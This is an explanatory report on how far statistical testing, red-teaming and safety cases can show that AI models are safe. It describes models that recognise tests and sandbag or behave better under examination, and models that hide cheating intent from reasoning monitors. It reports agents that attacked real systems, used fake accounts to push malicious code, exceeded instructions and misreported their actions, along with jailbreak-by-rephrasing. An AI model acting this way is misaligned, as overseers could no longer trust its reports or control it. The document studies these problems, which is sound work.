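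By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, because the 95% upper bound for a count of 3 is only about 8. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

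Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, and it adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. The human data exclude freeways. The comparison for crashes with any injury also corrects for crashes that people don't report to the police, but the comparison for serious injuries doesn't. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

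The data provide less evidence about deaths, which Waymo groups with serious injuries. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's figure. One death would raise the upper bound on the death rate to about 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate in 2013.

Self-driving cars produced enough data to assess their safety statistically only after the public had started riding in them. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says it uses other methods to decide whether its cars are ready. A popular chatbot could produce data even faster. At 100 million conversations a day, it would reach three billion in a month. This would work for failures that people notice and survive, such as bad medical advice, but not for catastrophic failures, because the data would reveal the problem only after a catastrophe had happened.

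### What the rule of three assumes

In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's reasoning and notes that it assumes the car and its use do not change. The rule of three likewise assumes that the trials are independent, that the test cases come from the same mix as real use, and that the system stays the same.

Testers can easily break the first assumption by accident. Suppose they ask a model 30 questions 100 times each and see no failures. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, the 3,000 runs amount to about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10.

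The mix of test cases matters just as much. Suppose a model always fails on one type of request, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test cases but 1 in 100 requests from real users. It would probably pass 3,000 tests and then fail on 1% of real requests, ten times the supposed upper bound of 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini note that even an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another. A model that can detect testing may also behave differently in use, however well the testers choose their questions.

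A change to the system can make earlier test results irrelevant. A repair may introduce a new fault, and the most direct way to find out is to run another long test. Companies also update driving software and AI models often, so data from several years of use come from a series of versions.

An attacker deliberately breaks the second assumption by looking for requests that fail, while the rule bounds only the average failure rate over ordinary requests. Suppose one request in ten billion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and share it.

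The arithmetic of the rule also helps attackers who keep trying. If a request works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Small changes of wording may be enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor rephrasing.

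A developer can hire people to attack its system before release, and any successful attack reveals a real flaw. But if all the attacks fail, there is no equivalent of 3/*n* for calculating how likely a different attacker with more time is to succeed.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only passes and failures also ignores near misses. Suppose two models each refuse 1,000 dangerous requests, but one has a 1 in 10 million chance of complying each time and the other has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The rule of three gives both the same upper bound on the failure rate, although the second is 2,000 times as likely to fail.

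*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) assigns each test query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. Because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, testers can work out the probability of a given harmful answer without waiting for the model to write it. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the sample to the much larger number of queries the model will receive in use.

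The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many distributions follow a simple pattern. A simplified, invented example converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assumes that the score rises by the same amount each time queries become ten times rarer. In the example, the first three rows come from a test of a few thousand queries, and the rest continue the pattern.

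| Share of queries at or above this level | Score | Chance of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −3.5 | About 4 in a million billion |
| 1 in 100 | −3.0 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.5 | About 5 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.0 | About 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.5 | About 1 in 90 |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | −1.0 | About 1 in 15 |

The testers would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but they could predict that among a million queries about one would have at least a 1 in 15 chance of producing a harmful answer.

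*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* tested forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given level when none had done so in the evaluation. This test used the probabilities of revealing keywords because the probabilities for whole answers tended to be very small. The forecasts were effective in all the settings tested. The paper also compared its method, called Gumbel-tail, with a common alternative, a log-normal curve. The log-normal curve moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities, which led to extreme underestimates of how often bad queries would occur.

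This comparison shows how much the answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Butler and Finelli warned about the same risk when engineers extrapolate from moderate to very high reliability. A hidden backdoor would not fit any smooth curve, because ordinary queries would show no trace of it. Testers still have to name the behaviour in advance and use queries that resemble those of real users.

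### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to base a formal certificate on sampling. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions the certificate will cover, such as glare or scratches on a camera lens. The developer must then show that the system meets that limit. The regulator makes the value judgment in public, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test without seeing the system's parameters.

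The test uses an existing method called RoMA. For a given picture, it makes many random variations within the permitted range, runs the network on each and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and transforms them if they don't. It then calculates how often a score would cross the level that counts as a failure. If the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and failure begins at 0.5, the failure level is six standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of crossing it is about 1 in a billion, and a tester could calculate this from only 1,000 variations.

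A sample this small can support a claim this strong only if the scores still follow the bell curve six standard deviations from the average. Suppose one variation in 100,000 triggers a separate flaw. A sample of 1,000 has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the scores would fit the bell curve and the certificate would give a failure rate of 1 in a billion, when the true rate was 10,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

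The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failures much more common than 1 in a billion. On the small drone networks that *Reluplex* studied, the method took less than 16 minutes, and its estimates were within 1% of exact calculations that took hours. On language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the check for normality, which invalidates the formal guarantee, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. An error of that size is small enough for a claim of 94% reliability, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

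To cover a whole category of pictures, such as those with pedestrians, a second tool averages the results for many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. It calculates the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. With *n* pictures and 99% confidence, the margin is √(4.6/(2*n*)). Levy and Perl note that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but they don't give it for their own target of 1 in a billion. That target would take about 2.3 billion billion pictures, whereas simple counting would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same confidence.

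Levy and Perl use an automatic braking system as their example, but they describe the procedure without reporting a measured failure rate. Their method starts from pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so it measures whether correct answers stay correct under disturbances, not how often the network is wrong to begin with. They also exclude malicious attacks and conditions outside the agreed range.

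A regulator could keep the same division of labour but set a less strict limit. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer could submit 30,000 independent trials without a failure, drawn from the conditions listed on the certificate, instead of relying on a bell curve.

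## Why test results may not predict behaviour in use

Tests are much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Thousands of test runs without a safety failure are evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A test that finds a danger relies much less on this assumption. If a model breaks into a well-defended network even once, it has the skill to do so. If it does not break in, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may have treated the exercise differently from real work.

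### Tests that found a danger

A clear example comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It describes AISI's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking control of the network's research systems, and no other help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

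Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Zorz also lists AISI's caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI system was responding to the attack, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. A set-up error also gave the models better access than AISI intended. The result shows that the model can find its own way through a hardened network under these conditions, but not that the public version could break into a particular hospital. Testing without safeguards makes sense to measure what the model can do, because safeguards can fail and anyone who stole the model's parameters could remove them.

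In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, a decision the company confirmed, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It had planned to launch the model in October, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) says the model could go beyond a user's instructions in tests and then fail to report accurately what it had done.

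These were alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do, whereas AISI's network measures what a model can do. OpenAI didn't need to know how often the behaviour would occur among millions of users to decide against the release. Its decision shows that testing can prevent a model's release, but it is harder to say what the company learns when a model passes.

### Why a failed attempt sets only a lower bound

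A model can do at least as well as its test score indicates, and perhaps better. How much better depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Testers can elicit more by writing better instructions, adding tools, allowing more time or attempts, or training the model further on the task.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested how a small change to the prompt affected PaLM, a Google language model. They gave it school-level maths problems along with a few solved examples. PaLM solved about 18% when the examples showed only the answers and about 57% when they also showed the working. The model's parameters were the same both times. An examiner who had only the first score would have badly underestimated the model and could not have detected the error from that score.

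Agents can gain even more from elicitation because they take many steps. AISI's earlier test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model's true success rate was 30%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing no success. AISI also plots completed steps against the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model processes, because a score is hard to interpret without that number.

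The December results are lower bounds too. According to Zorz, AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed a dozen times in a row, but at the usual 95% confidence level, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, and that limit applies only to the tools and budget in the test.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the challenges the company grades as hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "Elite", but a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came. GPT-6 Astra might have needed a few more hours, or abilities that no model will have for years.

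A developer can deal with this uncertainty by taking precautions unless it can show that a capability is absent. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that early results were so strong that it "cannot rule out" this level. It then increased its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit a model with such abilities.

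To argue that a model lacks a capability, testers need to give it more help than any likely attacker could. If criminals might spend $10,000 on an attack, for example, testers could spend $100,000, employ experts and remove the safeguards. If the model still failed, that would be fairly good evidence that those criminals could not succeed with it now. It would be weaker evidence about the following year, when better tools may be available for the same model. The result would also be misleading, however much help the testers gave, if the model was deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

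### Evaluation awareness

To sandbag on dangerous tasks, or to behave well only under examination, a model needs some ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Regulators have met a simple version of it in cars. Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to recognise official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and about 11 million cars had the software before American regulators exposed it in 2015. A language model can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, because its training data contain many published tests and test scenarios are often artificially neat compared with real requests.

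In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 conversations and records of agents at work from both, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test higher than a random piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Models did better on records of agents than on chats, and they were far better than chance at identifying what a test was for.

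This method prompts the model to look for signs of a test, which it may not do otherwise. Testers therefore also read the reasoning that models write before they answer and count unprompted remarks about tests. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, Anthropic reported such remarks in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor.

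Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used both methods. They had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research, but confirmed no cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, although both could tell tests from real use when asked. A model that makes fewer such remarks may therefore be less suspicious, or may only be writing down fewer of its suspicions.

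AISI later tested whether newer models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI advises caution about these figures because models are increasingly aware of being tested and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 4.7's score of zero could mean that it was the safest of the four or the best at recognising a test.

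Experiments suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned tests more often. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more aware of the test, covert actions became rarer, and when they made it less aware, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from recognising the test, so an examiner who saw only the two percentages would overestimate the effect of the training.

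### Attacks on real systems during tests

Evaluation awareness can distort results in the other direction, because a model may behave worse if it treats a situation as a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it.

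In July, Anthropic explained the first three incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw pieces of the same evidence without the rest of the task, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that let it carry on.

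Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, so its attack can't be excused by saying it thought the target was simulated. It attacked because it assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it did so much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

These incidents show that a model can write that nothing is real while it damages real systems. That is a good reason for examiners not to discount bad behaviour in a test when the model has made the same remark.

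Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. It happened in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, a situation the company had never tested. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as bad, so the behaviour was rare overall. The company has since added such an exercise to its tests. It expects that other gaps remain, and describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

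Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation to compare models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. In a real network, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly stated that it was simulated and carried on. The 30% figure is therefore hard to interpret, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to the real world.

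### When written reasoning stops being a good guide

Many of these findings come from reading what models write before they act. Training can make this evidence less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, trained a model on programming tasks. It learned to cheat, for example by making a program's tests pass without writing working code. The model often wrote that it planned to cheat, so a second model could catch it by reading its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such statements during training, the model learned to hide its intent and still cheated often.

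An examiner who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure directly on written reasoning. A certifier would have to ask how a developer trained its model before deciding how far to trust the reasoning the model wrote in tests.

Even reasoning that looks honest can mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested a new program that monitors models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The program would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed.

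### Cohen's dilemma

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and three colleagues, including Russell, argue that testing fails completely for AI agents that plan over long periods to collect as much reward as possible, where the reward is a signal that people control.

1. People can withhold the reward, so an agent that maximises it has an incentive to take that power away from them.
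2. A sufficiently capable agent could find a way to do so if it had the opportunity.
3. A safety test must find out whether the agent would use such an opportunity, and the test either provides a real one or doesn't.
4. If the opportunity is real, the agent might take it and succeed, so the test is dangerous.
5. If the opportunity isn't real, a capable agent may notice. It then has a reason to behave well, because people are unlikely to deploy an agent that fails.
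6. A dangerous agent can therefore pass the safe version of the test, so a pass is not convincing evidence of safety.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should control the resources needed to build them.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that an agent is safe the more often a dangerous agent would recognise the test. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that a safe agent always passes while a dangerous one passes only if it recognises the test. If a dangerous agent recognises the test one time in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If it recognises the test nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. Repeating the test doesn't help much when the agent can recognise it by the same features each time.

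A mild form of the dilemma between safe and realistic testing appeared in 2026. AISI used to give models internet access during its hacking exercises, which made the exercises more realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access as standard, so its tests are now safer but less like real use. Newer models have behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved or noticed they were being tested.

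These cases also show that the dilemma does not yet fully apply to current models. Mythos 5 failed in ways that taught testers a great deal, rather than behaving well in order to pass a test. Current models also differ from the agents in the argument because developers train them partly to imitate text and partly to earn rewards on tasks. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The first premise becomes more plausible as developers use more reward-based training on longer tasks.

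Testers can also offer an agent an opportunity that looks valuable but could do only limited damage, so tests need not be either real or fake, as the dilemma assumes. An agent that is unsure whether it is being tested has a reason to keep behaving well after release. But the good behaviour would last only as long as the doubt, so this is a weak basis for certifying the agent as safe.

### Why crash tests and drug trials work

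Even models with no hidden aims can behave differently in use than in tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that regulators can trust tests of cars and drugs because a causal theory connects the test to later use. In a crash, the force on a car increases with its deceleration. If a car protects its passengers at 50 km/h, it should therefore protect them in similar crashes at lower speeds, so one test covers many future accidents. Similarly, if a patient's weight affects how the body absorbs a drug, a trial of a dose in people of a certain weight predicts its effect on others of that weight.

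Stanovsky and colleagues argue that nobody has such a theory for neural networks, because training lets a network use any pattern that helps, including accidental ones. They imagine a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests from children. In the regulator's test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refuses only requests with that word would get a perfect score, but it would still answer "provide instructions for building a bomb", which lacks that word. Some real networks have learned patterns this crude. One tended to answer yes to any question that included the phrase "Do you see a", and another classified all sports pictures as tennis.

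In Irregular's results, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones. These gaps may be partly due to chance, but an examiner could not safely assume that success on hard tasks means a model will also succeed on easier ones.

Testing AI models does differ from testing cars and drugs, but less sharply than the paper suggests. Crashes vary in more than speed. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars so that only the outer quarter of the front hit the barrier, and 3 of the first 11 models earned a good or acceptable rating. Many of the others had done well in older tests, which their makers had designed them to pass. Drug trials can predict average results even when the theory of how the drug works is poor, as long as the trial patients are a fair sample of later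 ones. Theory matters most when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, which is also when tests of AI models are least reliable.

Levy and Perl rely on sampling for this reason. (Perl also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*.) But their statistical certificate needs a stated range of conditions, which a frontier model lacks.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that a person should approve each high-risk decision an AI system makes, and that sellers of lower-risk products should define the possible failures and warn users that nobody can fully prevent them. Human approval is useful when the person can recognise a bad decision, but it offers less protection when a model works faster than anyone can check or handles problems its supervisors don't understand.

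### Making tests more like real use

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by making the test more realistic. For a chatbot, they can take real requests, remove personal details and have a new model answer them. These requests contain few signs of a test because people wrote them for other reasons. Agents are harder to test this way because they also need tools that respond. An agent may recognise that simulated tools are part of a test, but it can cause damage if testers give it real ones.

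Realistic tests can also miss misbehaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances. AISI warns that its current methods might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. It wants to develop methods that actively search for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might let examiners check whether good behaviour depends on recognising the test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests, in work for the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests. Experiments like this give a rough estimate of how much evaluation awareness affects a score, although suppressing one pattern may affect others. The evidence is often ambiguous. In the September 2026 assessment, a study of Mythos 5's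 internal activity "weakly suggested" that the model's statements about the simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such evidence can help an investigation, but it would not be enough to justify a certificate.

Staged release avoids some of these problems by collecting evidence from real use. The developer gives the model to a small group first and lets more people use it if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months. Evaluation awareness matters less in real use, because there is no test for the model to recognise. But a small group will not reveal rare failures, and the developer must be able to survive the failures it does find and then withdraw the model, which it cannot fully do once people have downloaded the parameters.

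Staged release would also have come too late to prevent Anthropic's four incidents, which happened in the kind of tests it runs before release. Isolating the test systems from the internet would probably have prevented the incidents, as Anthropic concluded, without anyone having to predict what the models would do.

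## How safety cases turn evidence into a claim of safety

A safety case is a document in which a developer uses evidence, such as test results, to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated real-world use. It includes the claim, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. If the developer doesn't write down the reasoning, an examiner has no specific argument to challenge.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

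Suppose an engineer claims that a lift cabin will not fall. She divides this into two narrower claims that she can test: the cable can hold the heaviest permitted load, and the brakes will stop the cabin if the cable breaks. A load test supports the first claim, and a drop test supports the second. The argument is that these two claims are enough, because the cabin can fall only if the cable and the brakes both fail. An examiner could accept both test reports and still reject the case, for example because the engineer tested a new cable but the lift will run for twenty years.

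Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim is in a box at the top, lines lead down through the reasoning to narrower claims, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and by 2014 about three-quarters of its military aircraft had a safety case in this notation, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

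The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when a gas leak on the North Sea oil platform led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators be required to show the regulator that they had identified and controlled the major hazards on each installation. Until then, regulators had relied mainly on detailed rules, and a platform could comply with them even if nobody had considered how a leak, a fire and a blocked escape route might combine. Regulations introduced in 1992 put Cullen's recommendation into effect, and an operator now needs the Health and Safety Executive to accept its safety case before an installation can operate.

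People who want to regulate AI like safety cases for similar reasons. A developer knows its system better than any regulator does, and few detailed standards exist to check the system against. But oil companies could draw on decades of records of leaks, fires and valve failures, while AI developers have no such records for catastrophes.

### Four kinds of argument for AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to frontier AI. In this version, the developer argues that the probability of its system causing a catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%. It lists the outcomes it must rule out, such as a model's parameters leaving its servers. It then divides its products into smaller systems and examines them separately before examining them together.

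The developer can use four kinds of argument, which Clymer and colleagues illustrate with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that a model could not cause the harm even if the developer removed every restriction, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. A control argument claims that safeguards such as filters and monitoring prevent the harm, as jail does for the robber. A trustworthiness argument claims that a model could cause the harm but reliably won't, like a robber who is able to steal the diamond but doesn't. A deference argument relies on AI advisers whose judgment is at least as good as that of human experts, much as one might rely on the head of the security service to vouch that the diamond is safe.

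Inability arguments are the ones that most clearly weaken as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues rate them as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to fail for a model that could do half of all paid mental work, because such a model could probably earn enough money online to keep itself running. In cybersecurity, inability arguments have arguably failed already. After GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest simulated network, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model was unable to attack a company.

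Control arguments last longer, but only while the safeguards can stop the people and models trying to get around them and the developer keeps the parameters secure. Clymer and colleagues want testers to assume that some users and some copies of the model will pursue the best plan they can find for causing harm. If skilled testers try such plans and always fail, the developer has evidence for control that doesn't depend on the model's intentions.

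Trustworthiness is harder to support because the evidence is good behaviour in tests. Tests may miss rare failures, and a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues think that showing a model isn't waiting for an opportunity to misbehave will probably take fundamental advances in research. Deference depends on trustworthiness too, since someone must first show that the AI adviser is honest. None of the 16 example arguments in their paper gets full marks on all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

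### A case about biological weapons

A developer might claim that, for a year after release, its model will give no material help with a biological weapon to someone with basic training in biology. "Material" needs a definition, such as making success noticeably more likely than it would be with a search engine and older models. The case below uses an inability argument and adapts its sub-claims from Clymer and colleagues. The confidence figures are invented.

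| Step | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Testers found the important ways a user could seek help | Biologists and security experts looked for months | Real users may think of others | 90% |
| Test tasks | A model that fails the tasks cannot give material help | Experts compared the tasks with the stages of real work | The tasks may leave out a kind of help that matters | 85% |
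| Results | The model failed the tasks, even after training on them | Scores that a second team checked | Mistakes in grading | 98% |
| Elicitation | The training would have revealed a hidden ability | The same training revealed abilities in models that other researchers had taught to hide them | This model may hide its abilities in another way | 90% |
| Later changes | The model will stay unable for the year | Secure parameters and repeated tests | New tools, theft or further training | 90% |

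The weakest step is the choice of test tasks. Testers can't safely have a model help make a real weapon to see whether it works, so they need a harmless substitute. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about weapons development on which a model must not score above 50%. But a model may know the facts and still be unable to guide anyone through laboratory work, or it may score badly and still be good at working out why an experiment failed. A trial in which volunteers attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model would measure its practical help more directly, though it would take longer and cost more.

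The developer can strengthen the case by showing a margin of safety. If the model also fails much easier tasks, a small gap in the test is less likely to have hidden a dangerous ability, and a slightly better tool is less likely to give the model one.

For some current models, the results probably wouldn't support the case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help relevant threat actors. A developer in that position has to base its case on control instead. It might claim that its filters recognise dangerous requests, that users can't get around them, that every conversation passes through them and that nobody can steal the model's parameters.

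In that argument, the claim that every conversation passes through a filter needs its own evidence, even if it sounds like a formality. Good test results provide no evidence about conversations the filter never checks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months of contractor traffic.

### How confidence falls when every step must hold

None of the five confidence figures is below 85%. If the steps are independent, however, the probability that all of them hold is

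0.90 × 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.61.

The case therefore has about a 39% chance of containing at least one false step. For a five-step case to reach 99.9% confidence, each step would need about 99.98%. Dividing a claim into more steps makes each one easier to examine but also adds places where the case can fail.

A model can be harmless even if a step in its safety case is false, for example because the test tasks were badly chosen. So a 39% chance of a false step doesn't mean a 39% chance that the model is dangerous, or that an attack will happen. If the main claim would still be true half the time when a step fails, its overall probability is about 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.5, or 80%. But the safety case gives no evidence for the assumption of one half, so an examiner who relies on the case alone can conclude only that the probability is at least 61%.

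The steps are unlikely to be independent. The same biologists may have searched for ways to misuse the model and designed the test tasks, so if they overlooked one kind of help the model could give, both steps would fail. An assessor should therefore estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones hold. If the test tasks have an 85% chance of being adequate overall but a 92% chance when the search was thorough, the total rises from 61% to 66%. If nobody knows how the steps are related, the figures in the table guarantee only that the total is between 53% and 85%.

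Shared mistakes therefore make a chain of steps slightly more likely to hold, because failures that overlap spoil fewer cases than failures that happen separately. But they make the case weaker when a developer uses one argument as a backup for another. Suppose the developer adds a control argument with a confidence of 90%, and either argument would be enough. If the two are independent, both fail only 0.39 × 0.10, or about 4%, of the time. If the control argument fails only when the inability argument does too, both fail 10% of the time, and the inability argument adds nothing. This could happen if the developer overlooked the same kind of help in both the test tasks and the filter's instructions.

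### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes documents that work much like safety cases, starting in October 2025 with a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It chose the name "risk report" to make clear that it wasn't claiming to have reached a level of risk set in advance. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the report's authors says that internal reviewers and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disputed some of the framing and details but agreed that the risk was very low.

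In February 2026, Anthropic published a broader report on catastrophic risks, the first in a series due every three to six months. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anyone who read only the published report had to take some of the evidence on trust.

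In April 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with some passages redacted, bases its misalignment section on eight claims. It divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each, it considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm would get past the company's defences. Multiplying these three factors would give the expected harm, but the report mostly uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of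 numbers.

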